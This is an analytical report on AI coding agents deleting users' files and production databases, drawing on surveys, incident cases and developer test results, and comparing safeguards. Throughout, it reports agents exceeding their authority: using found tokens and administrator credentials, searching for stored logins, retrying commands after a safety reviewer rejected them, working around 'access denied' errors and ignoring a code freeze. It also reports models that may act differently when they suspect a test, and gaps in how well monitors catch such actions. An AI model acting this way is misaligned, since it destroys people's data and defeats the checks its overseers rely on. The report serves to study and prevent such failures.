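Among organisations that had incidents, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, according to The Paypers. About 28% of all respondents therefore reported disruption. Claw Times also lists unintended actions in business processes (41%) and delays to services (31%). Neither source lists deletion separately. It would probably count as disruption, but that category would also include less serious incidents, such as an agent delaying orders for an hour.

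No respondent reported an incident without material business impact, which is odd because small faults are far more common than serious ones in most computer systems. Respondents may have left out minor incidents, in which case the survey would understate how many organisations had any incident.

Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by the AI security company Zenity, found that 47% had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, which is 18 percentage points lower. A random sample of 418 would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in wording or in who was surveyed probably contributed.

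Panterra Group surveyed 406 IT decision makers for Spacelift, all at North American organisations with more than 250 employees, and 93% reported an infrastructure incident caused by reliance on AI tools. The survey was not limited to incidents involving agents, so an outage could count if an engineer copied faulty settings from a chatbot into a Terraform file and ran it by hand.

Only 20% of Spacelift's respondents tracked the error rate of AI-generated changes, so at least 73% must have reported an incident without keeping such figures. People can remember an outage without records, but judging whether AI caused it is harder, as the dispute over Kiro showed.

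Two other surveys produced figures of about 80%, again for different things. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership within a year. Such an incident could be a chatbot's embarrassing answer to a customer. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four in five organisations surveyed had suffered outages from AI code, which can fail long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

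Surveys like these are also a poor measure of how often deletions happen, because they count each affected organisation once, whether it lost one test file or ten live databases.

### From nine cases to a rate

Dividing StackGen's nine cases by its 109,000 incidents gives about one in 12,000. It is tempting to read this as the risk of using an agent, but other denominators are just as easy to find:

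| Deletions | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StackGen's 9 | 180,000 public records | 1 in 20,000 |
| StackGen's 9 | 109,000 incidents | 1 in 12,000 |
| StackGen's 9 | About 10,900 AI incidents, if one in ten of the 109,000 involved AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Cyera's 65 | 7,246 AI incident records | 1 in 111 |
| Cyera's 65 | 344 verified incidents | 1 in 5 |

All of these figures are shares of published material. If StackGen added another 109,000 ordinary outages to its collection, its result would fall to one in 24,000, but the risk to databases would be unchanged. Calculating the risk per company or per session would require the number of companies that use agents or the number of sessions they run, and the table includes neither.

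StackGen's count of nine published cases is consistent with very different deletion rates. Suppose developers around the world run ten million agent sessions a day. If one session in a million ended with the deletion of a live database, there would be ten deletions a day, or about 6,000 over the twenty months that the count may cover, and only about one in 670 would have been published. If the nine published cases were the only deletions, the rate would be one in about 670 million sessions.

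At the same invented rate of one in a million, a company running 1,000 sessions a day could expect a deletion about every 1,000 days, or a little less than three years. But an agent can only delete a live database it has access to. If only one session in a hundred has a credential that allows such a deletion, the rate among those sessions is one in 10,000. A company that ran 1,000 of them in a year would have nearly a 10% chance of losing a database. For a developer deciding whether to give an agent production access, the one-in-10,000 rate is far more useful than the average over all sessions.

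Companies that make agents are in a good position to supply some of the missing numbers. Anthropic has published the share of permission prompts that users approve, so it evidently collects data on how people use Claude Code. Counting deletions would be harder because, in the logs, the `prisma migrate diff` command that emptied a live database could look just like one that harmlessly compared two versions.

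### Deletions that stay private

Most of the best-known cases became public because the people who lost the data chose to write about them, as Jason Lemkin, Alexey Grigorev, Jer Crane and the Supabase developer did. Kiro's alleged role in the AWS outage came out because employees spoke to the Financial Times.

Small companies and individual developers are probably overrepresented in the public record, because a founder can decide alone to publish and may get help by doing so, as Crane did when his message reached Railway's chief executive. An engineer at a bank would need permission, and the bank would have little reason to give it. Cyera reports, based on conversations with customers, that many organisations are reluctant to disclose such incidents or consider them too minor to mention.

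Some companies may not know that an agent was responsible for a deletion. In the past year, 82% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Token Security had discovered agents they hadn't known about. If one of those agents deleted a table using an employee's login, the company might blame the employee or a faulty script.

Legal reporting duties are unlikely to reveal how often such deletions happen. According to Booth, the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities. A weekend of missing car rental bookings probably wouldn't qualify. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has launched a site that accepts confidential reports, but the examples Anti-Corruption Report gives are malicious acts such as tampering with models and cloning voices.

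Company filings are another possible source, since listed US companies must tell investors about important risks and events. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. However, many of the statements were generic or gave few details about how the company would reduce the risk, and a warning that AI may malfunction doesn't show whether an agent has already deleted something.

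Companies announce important events on a separate form, the 8-K. Between November 2022 and September 2025, they filed 7,856 of these forms that mentioned AI, almost all about commercial matters such as partnerships and computing contracts. Many deletions would never appear there, because small private companies don't file 8-Ks, and a company as large as Amazon could reasonably decide that a 13-hour outage of a spending tool was too minor to report to investors.

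Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that governments should collect good safety statistics. Otherwise, he said, people will blame the most responsible companies for harm done by the least responsible. This applies to agents too, because a company whose customers publish its agents' mistakes can look worse than one whose customers don't.

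### Press attention and the sixfold rise

Press attention can make deletions look more common than they are. An agent that wipes a database in nine seconds and then "confesses" is more newsworthy than millions of sessions in which nothing went wrong. One dramatic case can also produce many records. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA all describe the same accident. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club each appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, so anyone using both sources, as Cyera did, has to merge the duplicate entries.

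Duplicates are a bigger problem for StackGen's totals than for its nine cases. A person can read nine reports and notice that two involve the same company, but can't check 180,000 records this way.

Changes in use and in the share of incidents published could also affect the sixfold rise in AI incidents that StackGen reported over three years. The number of published incidents equals the amount of use times the incidents per use times the share of incidents published. If use tripled and the share published doubled, the total would rise sixfold with no change in the risk per use. If use instead rose twelvefold and the share published stayed the same, a sixfold rise would mean that the risk per use had halved.

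A sixfold rise over three years averages about 82% a year. Incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose more slowly, by 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to figures cited by RockCyber. But the database's editors can process only a limited number of reports, and Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that coverage of AI has grown faster than coverage of the harm it does, though news coverage is only a rough guide to how much AI is used.

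The use of agents seems to be growing quickly. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, conducted with the identity company Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, and 31% expected to have between 101 and 500 a year later. The later figure is only an expectation, and the respondents didn't agree on what counts as an agent, so the survey doesn't give the growth rate needed to adjust StackGen's figure.

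The rise may also have little to do with deletions. In the AI Incident Database, reports of people using AI maliciously, especially for scams and disinformation, grew the most, increasing eightfold since 2022. StackGen looked at a different mix of incidents, covering security, privacy and operations, but its total could still rise steeply without more accidents caused by agents.

The jump in incidents that Cyera reported for December 2025 is more relevant here because it concerns harm done by AI systems. Cyera attributes the jump to companies letting agents act unattended, and argues that incidents followed "the new permissions rather than any new model release". That explanation is reasonable, but Cyera didn't measure permissions or sessions. Incidents would also have risen if many more people had started using agents with the same permissions as before.

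To separate growth in use from a change in risk, researchers would need a fixed group of companies that recorded every agent session and database deletion over several years. If by the end the companies were running ten times as many sessions and losing six times as many databases, the risk per session would have fallen by 40%.

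## What tests show about destructive actions by AI models

A developer knows how many times it ran a model in a test, unlike in the published incidents. OpenAI tests its models for destructive actions before release and publishes the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Its models' scores on the main measure improved until April 2026 and then worsened in July. These scores don't show how likely the agents in the Replit, DataTalks.Club, Supabase and PocketOS cases were to fail, because those agents ran on Anthropic's models.

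### Overwriting a user's work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. This problem led to the main test. An agent that finds a file has changed since it last worked on it may mistake the change for an error and restore its own version, which erases the user's edit. A casual request such as "clean the folder" can also be risky, because the agent may run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

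OpenAI tried to train this behaviour out of GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the coding model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI also instructed Codex to raise such conflicts with the user before continuing.

The test gives the model a task in a workspace where testers have planted a user's changes and data. The model fails if it overwrites them. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (all 2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

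| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved it and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | – |
| GPT-5.5, in April | 90% | – |
| GPT-5.5, in July | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz welcomed the rise in scores from 66% to 76% and then to 88%, but pointed out that the model still failed 12% of the time. OpenAI describes Sol's score as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but Sol failed 17% of the time compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, or about 40% more often. The gap is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. It could easily be chance with 100 tasks, but almost certainly wouldn't be with 5,000.

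OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be careful, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without these prompts so that it could work more independently. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 still had its cautious prompt in the July comparison. If it did, the test was harder for Sol.

The last column matters because an agent that did nothing would preserve everything. If both columns describe the same runs, GPT-5.5 preserved the data but got the task wrong in 44% of runs, compared with 39% for Sol. GPT-5.5's five-point lead in preserving data would then come entirely from runs in which it got the task wrong, though many users would still prefer a failed task to a lost file.

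OpenAI planted the data where Sol was likely to damage it, so the result doesn't mean that Sol destroys something in 17% of ordinary tasks. The test is also about changes in a workspace, and a model that is careful with a colleague's edits could still misunderstand a database command.

### Undoing changes after a long session

The March and April cards include a second, harder test. The model works for a long time in a workspace where a simulated user is also making changes, and must then undo its own changes without altering the user's.

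| Model | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 9% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 57% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave users' edits alone, and its score on the first test rose 12 points to 88%. On this test, it did worse than the previous model and lost the user's work in 92% of runs. Someone who had seen only the first score would have thought the model fairly safe to use for a clean-up.

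OpenAI responded by training later models on this situation too, and the scores rose, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of runs. The sessions were deliberately difficult, but people commonly ask an agent to undo what it just did, often when a session has already gone wrong.

### Replaying real coding work

For an estimate closer to normal use, OpenAI replays tasks that its staff gave to Codex. It keeps the conversation up to a certain point and has the new model write the next turn. Another model simulates the output of each command, using a copy of the code, so the new model can't damage anything real. A monitoring model then grades any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It has access to the new model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Severity 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Deleting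 data from cloud storage without asking is one of OpenAI's examples.

In April, OpenAI reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, compares Sol with its successor, Astra, on 54,218 tasks. The monitor raised 73 severity-3 flags for Sol (0.135%) and 34 for Astra (0.063%).

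The comparison between Sol and Astra is much more reliable than the one between Sol and GPT-5.5, because Sol and Astra got the same tasks and the same monitor. OpenAI widened the monitor's categories from 6 to 11 before the September comparison, and had already warned in July that the severity levels weren't directly comparable between cards. The 13-fold difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't establish that Sol was 13 times worse.

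At a rate of 0.135%, Sol would take about 1,350 severity-3 actions if customers gave it a million similar tasks in a day, although only some would be deletions. The monitor also misses some cases. When OpenAI tried the April version on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severity 3, it caught 97.6%, but it caught only 69% of those that staff considered borderline.

The July card describes cases from OpenAI's use of Sol. In one, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down active programs and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. In another, a job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden folders for stored logins and copied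 them to the machine running the job. The user had asked it to keep the job going, but hadn't authorised it to search for logins or copy them. Cursor's agent similarly used a token it had found in the PocketOS case.

Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol, but OpenAI reports that it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one example, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a staging workspace. When Astra was denied access through the usual route, it tried to write to the underlying database through an administrator's connection. In another, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

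Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. It mentioned this possibility in its chain of thought in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement. This check wouldn't detect suspicion that a model didn't write down. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model, as OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

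### When permission is unclear

OpenAI also built simulated workplaces for the September card, with email, messaging, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, items had similar names, and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be finished safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%.

OpenAI repeated the test with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions listing when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. With it, Sol's rate of destructive actions also fell to 0.0%, but Sol still carried out an unauthorised transaction in 7.4% of the relevant cases, down from 38.0%.

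The model could still fail sometimes despite its score of 0.0%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, but if there were 500, a model with a true failure rate of 0.6% would have about a one in twenty chance of having no failures.

Two more tests start just after something has blocked the agent, as several of the worst cases in the July and September cards did. One uses Codex's Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands. It has just rejected the agent's request, with an instruction not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, nearly always by sending much the same command again, while Astra never tried to get round it.

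In the other, the obstacle is part of the workplace, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI counts all of these runs as failures, which is strict, since people also look for another way when they are blocked, and OpenAI says the situations were mostly low-stakes. But an agent that treats a refusal as a technical problem to solve is dangerous on a machine with a forgotten production key, and even Astra's rate is high.

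### The deleted home directory

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026. The next day, Sol deleted most of the files in the home directory of Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, before he stopped it. The home directory is the folder on a Mac that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, Shumer was running Sol in Codex's Ultra mode, which gives the agent a lot of autonomy, and the deletion happened during a clean-up.

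The command was `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained how such commands came about in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Sol sometimes tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, at a temporary folder while it worked. It then deleted `$HOME` itself by mistake. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake" and said it was most common when users had given Codex full access with both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

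In Shumer's case the error was made by a sub-agent, another run of the model that the main agent gives part of a job. A sub-agent has only the information that the main agent passes on and whatever it finds itself. The main agent may have pointed `$HOME` somewhere else, and if the sub-agent didn't have that setting, the same name would have led to Shumer's real files. This is a guess, but it fits another report. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a developer named Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting his home directory. He recovered his files from backups.

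Sottiaux's explanation covers deleted files, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* also mentions developers who lost entire production databases. The AI Incident Database links Shumer's case to one such loss, in which Sol reportedly deleted a software engineer's production database during local testing. A mistake about `$HOME` would not normally affect a database on another company's servers, so those losses probably had a different cause.

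The main test would have been a poor measure of Shumer's risk. It measures whether a model preserves changes that a user has made in the workspace. Sol apparently mistook Shumer's home directory for a temporary folder of its own, which even a model that is careful with other people's files could do. The replayed tasks could in principle include such a mistake, but the monitor looks for signs of misbehaviour and might miss it, because the reasoning behind an honest mistake may look sensible.

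The deletion is consistent with the test results. A model that rarely does serious damage will do some within a day of release if enough people use it, and users who switch off the sandbox will suffer the most. OpenAI had written in the card that people should supervise Sol, particularly in long sessions.

### Why models do this

The July card attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with reading instructions too permissively, "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". Training could easily produce this. If the reward depends on whether the project's automatic checks pass at the end, a run that fixes the bug and deletes the user's notes gets the same reward as a run that only fixes the bug. Training then doesn't discourage the deletion unless someone added a check for the notes.

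OpenAI suspects that Sol got worse partly because it was more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI staff often use. It also suspects that the effect could be stronger when the standing instructions stressed persistence. The improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex may not be due to training alone, because OpenAI added the new instruction to Codex as well as changing the reward.

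The tests that begin with a refusal are the best evidence for overeagerness. The model has just received the refusal, so it can't have forgotten, and it usually has no reason to think the action is allowed. An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI includes in the September card, supports the point about permissive reading, although it used simulated hacking exercises rather than ordinary work. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly ruled it out.

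Another proposed cause is that instructions get lost in long sessions. The low scores for undoing changes are consistent with this but don't establish it, because that test differs from the first in task as well as length. A model might be bad at telling its own edits from the user's even five minutes into a session. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same task early and late in a session, and compare runs in which the harness kept the original instruction with runs in which a summary dropped it. In Jason Lemkin's case, the instruction to freeze the code was probably still in the prompt when the agent violated it.

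The remaining cause is a wrong belief about the environment. The agent that emptied a database with `prisma migrate diff` thought it was only reading, and Sol thought it was deleting a temporary folder. More respect for the user's wishes would have made little difference in either case. The confirmation policy might not have helped, because an agent asks before a deletion only if it knows it is about to delete something that matters. Kudish's case seems to combine two causes, since nobody had asked for the clean-up and the path was wrong.

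OpenAI's main score can't separate these causes. A model that overwrites an edit gets the same mark whether or not it noticed the edit. The chain of thought can help to tell the causes apart. OpenAI found that Sol's chain of thought described planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5's, which made destructive actions easier for a monitor to spot. But OpenAI reports a substantial drop in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's chain of thought, and Astra can also do more without writing down any reasoning.

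## Which safeguards would have stopped these deletions

How much damage an agent's mistake does depends largely on the agent's credential, the software that receives the command and the copies that survive.

| Case | How the agent got access | What it misjudged | What did the damage | Where the backups were | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit connected it to the app's only database | Unclear, but it ignored a code freeze | `npm run db:push` | In Replit's checkpoints | Lemkin used the rollback feature |
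| Kiro, December 2025 | Through the engineer's role, which was wider than the engineer knew | Probably the effect on a live service | Deleting and rebuilding the environment | Unknown | No reported data loss; service returned after 13 hours |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Grigorev let it run Terraform on his AWS account | Which systems the state file listed | `terraform destroy` | Visible snapshots went with the database; AWS had a hidden copy | AWS restored it in about 24 hours |
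| PocketOS, April 2026 | It found a token in an unrelated file | Probably that the volume belonged only to staging | A `volumeDelete` request | Visible snapshots went with the volume; Railway had other copies | Railway restored it in about two days |
| Supabase site, July 2026 | The developer connected it to the live database | Probably what the command would do | `prisma migrate diff` | Backups covered part of the data | The developer used backups and rebuilt the rest |

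### Narrow, short-lived credentials

The provider's software checks a credential's scope and expiry time on every request, so these limits hold even when the model is wrong about what it is doing.

A narrower role would have stopped Kiro. A read-only login would have saved the Supabase site, because Prisma can't drop tables through one. But the developer also wanted the agent to repair the database, so someone would eventually have had to grant wider access or make the repairs by hand.

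For PocketOS, an expiry time on the token might have helped more than a narrower scope. Railway had no token limited to managing domains, but Crane needed a token only while he was changing domains. If it had expired after an hour, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's connection for AI tools leaves no token on the developer's disk.

An expiry time on Grigorev's login would not have helped DataTalks.Club, because he was using it that evening and wanted the agent to create and delete systems with it.

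*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 53% said they restricted the agents' access. The researchers are academics with no such product to sell, but they recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey site Prolific, so the sample may not be typical. The figure may also overstate how many developers have effective limits, because a developer can wrongly believe that an agent's role is narrow, as the Amazon engineer did.

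### Separate accounts for production

A company can also keep production in a separate cloud account with its own logins. A login for the test account then won't work on production, so mistakes in the permissions matter less.

If Grigorev had put his new website in its own AWS account and given the agent only that login, `terraform destroy` could not have reached the course platform, even though the old state file would still have listed it. With separate test and production databases, the Replit agent's `db:push` would have run on test data. A development copy would have protected the Supabase site if the agent had received only that copy's address.

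Separate environments within one account offer less protection. PocketOS had staging and production environments on Railway, but Crane's token covered the whole account. Railway also lets administrators hide an environment's settings from other team members, but this would do little to stop an agent using an administrator's login.

Separation also fails if a production credential ends up in the test setup. Madden mentions an agent that was asked to change one field and dropped 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed at production. And separation doesn't help with work that has to happen in production, which may have included the job the engineers gave Kiro.

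### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

AWS offers deletion protection for databases. When it is on, AWS rejects requests to delete the database until someone turns the setting off with a separate request. Grigorev enabled protection in both AWS and Terraform after his loss. Deletion protection would have saved the course database from `terraform destroy`, although the servers would probably still have been deleted.

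Grigorev notes that anyone with enough access can turn off deletion protection from the command line, and an agent might do so. Madden points out that when database tools refuse a destructive command, the error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--accept-data-loss`. An agent trying to get the command to work may try that option next. Anthropic gives a similar example, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Deletion protection is therefore much stronger if the agent's credential can't change the setting.

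Delayed deletion would have saved Crane's database. With this safeguard, the provider accepts a deletion request but waits before carrying it out. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's software calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion. Railway also emails the customer a link to restore it.

In the forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer saw deleted volumes still listed because of the delay, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful method.

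Neither safeguard protects the data inside a database that isn't itself deleted. The commands in the Replit and Supabase cases emptied or dropped tables, which AWS's deletion protection would have allowed. Preventing that kind of loss requires a check in the database tool. If a change would destroy data, Prisma 8's command for updating a development database stops and lists the operations responsible. A developer can let it proceed, but only with those operations. Prisma 8 can also block an app's query if it would delete rows without specifying which ones. Madden accepts that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly.

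### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup doesn't prevent a deletion, but it limits the loss if the credential that can delete the original can't delete the backup. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, one credential could delete both the original and the backup, and the data survived only because the providers had their own copies.

A company can keep its own backup where agents can't reach it by exporting the database every night to an account with a different login and never giving that login to an agent. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends disconnected drives that the agent can't access, but these are inconvenient for a busy database.

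Grigorev now also stores backups in S3 with versioning on, so AWS keeps the earlier version of a file when someone deletes it. A person or agent with full rights to the account could still delete the old versions, so his rule that agents may no longer run Terraform commands is still important.

Backups would not have kept Cost Explorer online. They also preserve bad data, so if Lemkin had restored a copy made after the agent began inventing people, it would have included some of those fake records.

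### Approval gates

The most common safeguard in the survey by Wu and colleagues was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which 63% of developers did. Half required additional human review of high-risk changes, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Logs don't stop a deletion, but they can show what information an agent had when it chose a command, which is still unclear in several of these cases.

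*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products with approval gates that ask people to approve a whole plan, a set of changes to a file, or only actions that go beyond a sandbox.

Terraform's confirmation step would probably have saved Grigorev's database, and a confirmation prompt would probably have saved Crane's. At Amazon, a second engineer might have objected to deleting a live environment, but the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

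The Supabase deletion would have been harder to catch. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. These preferences are sensible, but they would lead people to approve the harmless-looking `prisma migrate diff`.

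### Why people approve by habit

After dozens of harmless requests, reading the next one closely seems like a waste of time. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers note that the true share is probably higher, because people were judging their own behaviour.

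Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still did this. A developer can check every line of the finished code and still miss a deletion, because the command that empties a database may not appear in that code.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but a large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. So publicity about cases like PocketOS probably won't be enough to make people read approval prompts.

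Reading an approval prompt doesn't always tell users enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` names a script but doesn't show what the script will do.

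Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many people probably reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they still have to read it first. Letting users write rules in advance is less promising. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules written by the participants blocked less overreach than approval of each action or an automated reviewer did, and participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

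Fatigue doesn't affect an automated check, but the check can still miss unauthorised actions. In an early test, Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. This could easily have happened at DataTalks.Club, where Grigorev had asked the agent to delete duplicates and `terraform destroy` looked like a way to do it. The check also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, so it might lack the information that a volume ID belongs to production. It might still have stopped the PocketOS agent earlier, because its rules block searches for usable credentials.

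Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting production data. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with the automated check. Developers may have used the two modes for different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

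### Written instructions

Crane described system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing." Written instructions like these are the weakest safeguard because they work only if the model follows them.

Replit's agent broke a clear ban, but a rule can fail even when the model tries to follow it. Grigorev's agent didn't recognise that its command would delete production, and the rule the PocketOS agent quoted covered only git commands. A developer can reword the rule after each failure but can't list every dangerous command in advance.

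Instructions are still worth writing because they take almost no effort, and a clear ban made a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with Astra. Explaining how a system works may help more than adding another prohibition. Railway offers "skills", files that describe an environment and list what an agent should check before it deploys an app. If the PocketOS agent had read in such a file that staging and production can share a volume, it might have chosen a different fix.

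### Whether the agent or the operator is at fault

Many people blame whoever gave the agent its access, arguing that a careless script or a junior employee could have done the same damage. Amazon made this argument about Kiro. Amit Zavery, an executive at the business software company ServiceNow, wrote in SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) that the PocketOS agent did what it was built to do and that "what failed was everything around it". Madden blames database tools and says agents "just stumble into the pitfalls faster".

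Others think agents create a new problem. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent is "a new kind of identity", one that "thinks rather than executes", and needs its own account, minimal permissions and a live record of its actions. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why they are doing it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. He also thinks people understand the difference between production and staging better than agents do.

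The Supabase case supports the first view most strongly. At least one person had emptied a database by making the same mistake with Prisma, and a script with the wrong address would have done the same. At DataTalks.Club, a junior employee could plausibly have unpacked the wrong state file and run `terraform destroy`, even if Grigorev would not have done so by hand.

The comparison with a script doesn't fit PocketOS. A script written to fix a fault in staging would have stopped when its login failed, unless someone had programmed it to search other files for a token. A junior employee might have looked for one, but would probably have asked before using it to delete a volume. The Replit case also fits poorly, since few employees would change a live database after being clearly told to change nothing. Whether the comparison fits Kiro depends on what the engineer asked for and approved, which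 Amazon hasn't disclosed.

The claim that agents look for ways around obstacles fits PocketOS best. It fits DataTalks.Club less well, because the agent told Grigorev when it changed its method, and he let it continue. The Supabase agent was probably just wrong about what the command did.

Speed was only part of the problem. Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly if Crane had sent the request himself, but a person would have spent several minutes finding the token and working out the request, and could have reconsidered in that time. ICAEW recommends a kill switch that immediately removes an agent's access, but nobody could have used one in nine seconds. Grigorev was watching and could have stepped in, but he thought the command was right.

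Abdelwahab also claims that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, while people stop and ask for help. But according to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production*, the Supabase agent stopped work to check for damage and then reported it. Replit's agent did make recovery harder, but by giving wrong advice.

Even if an agent behaved worse than a person would have, the people and companies involved share the responsibility. Each one's share depends largely on what they could reasonably have known. Replit gave customers who weren't developers a single shared database, so it deserves more of the blame than Lemkin. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, was largely right to blame himself.

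Crane's case is more evenly balanced. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that he answered his critics by asking whether a driver is to blame for a crash if the airbags they paid for don't exist. The comparison fits Cursor's advertised guardrails better than Railway's backups, whose limits were in the documentation.
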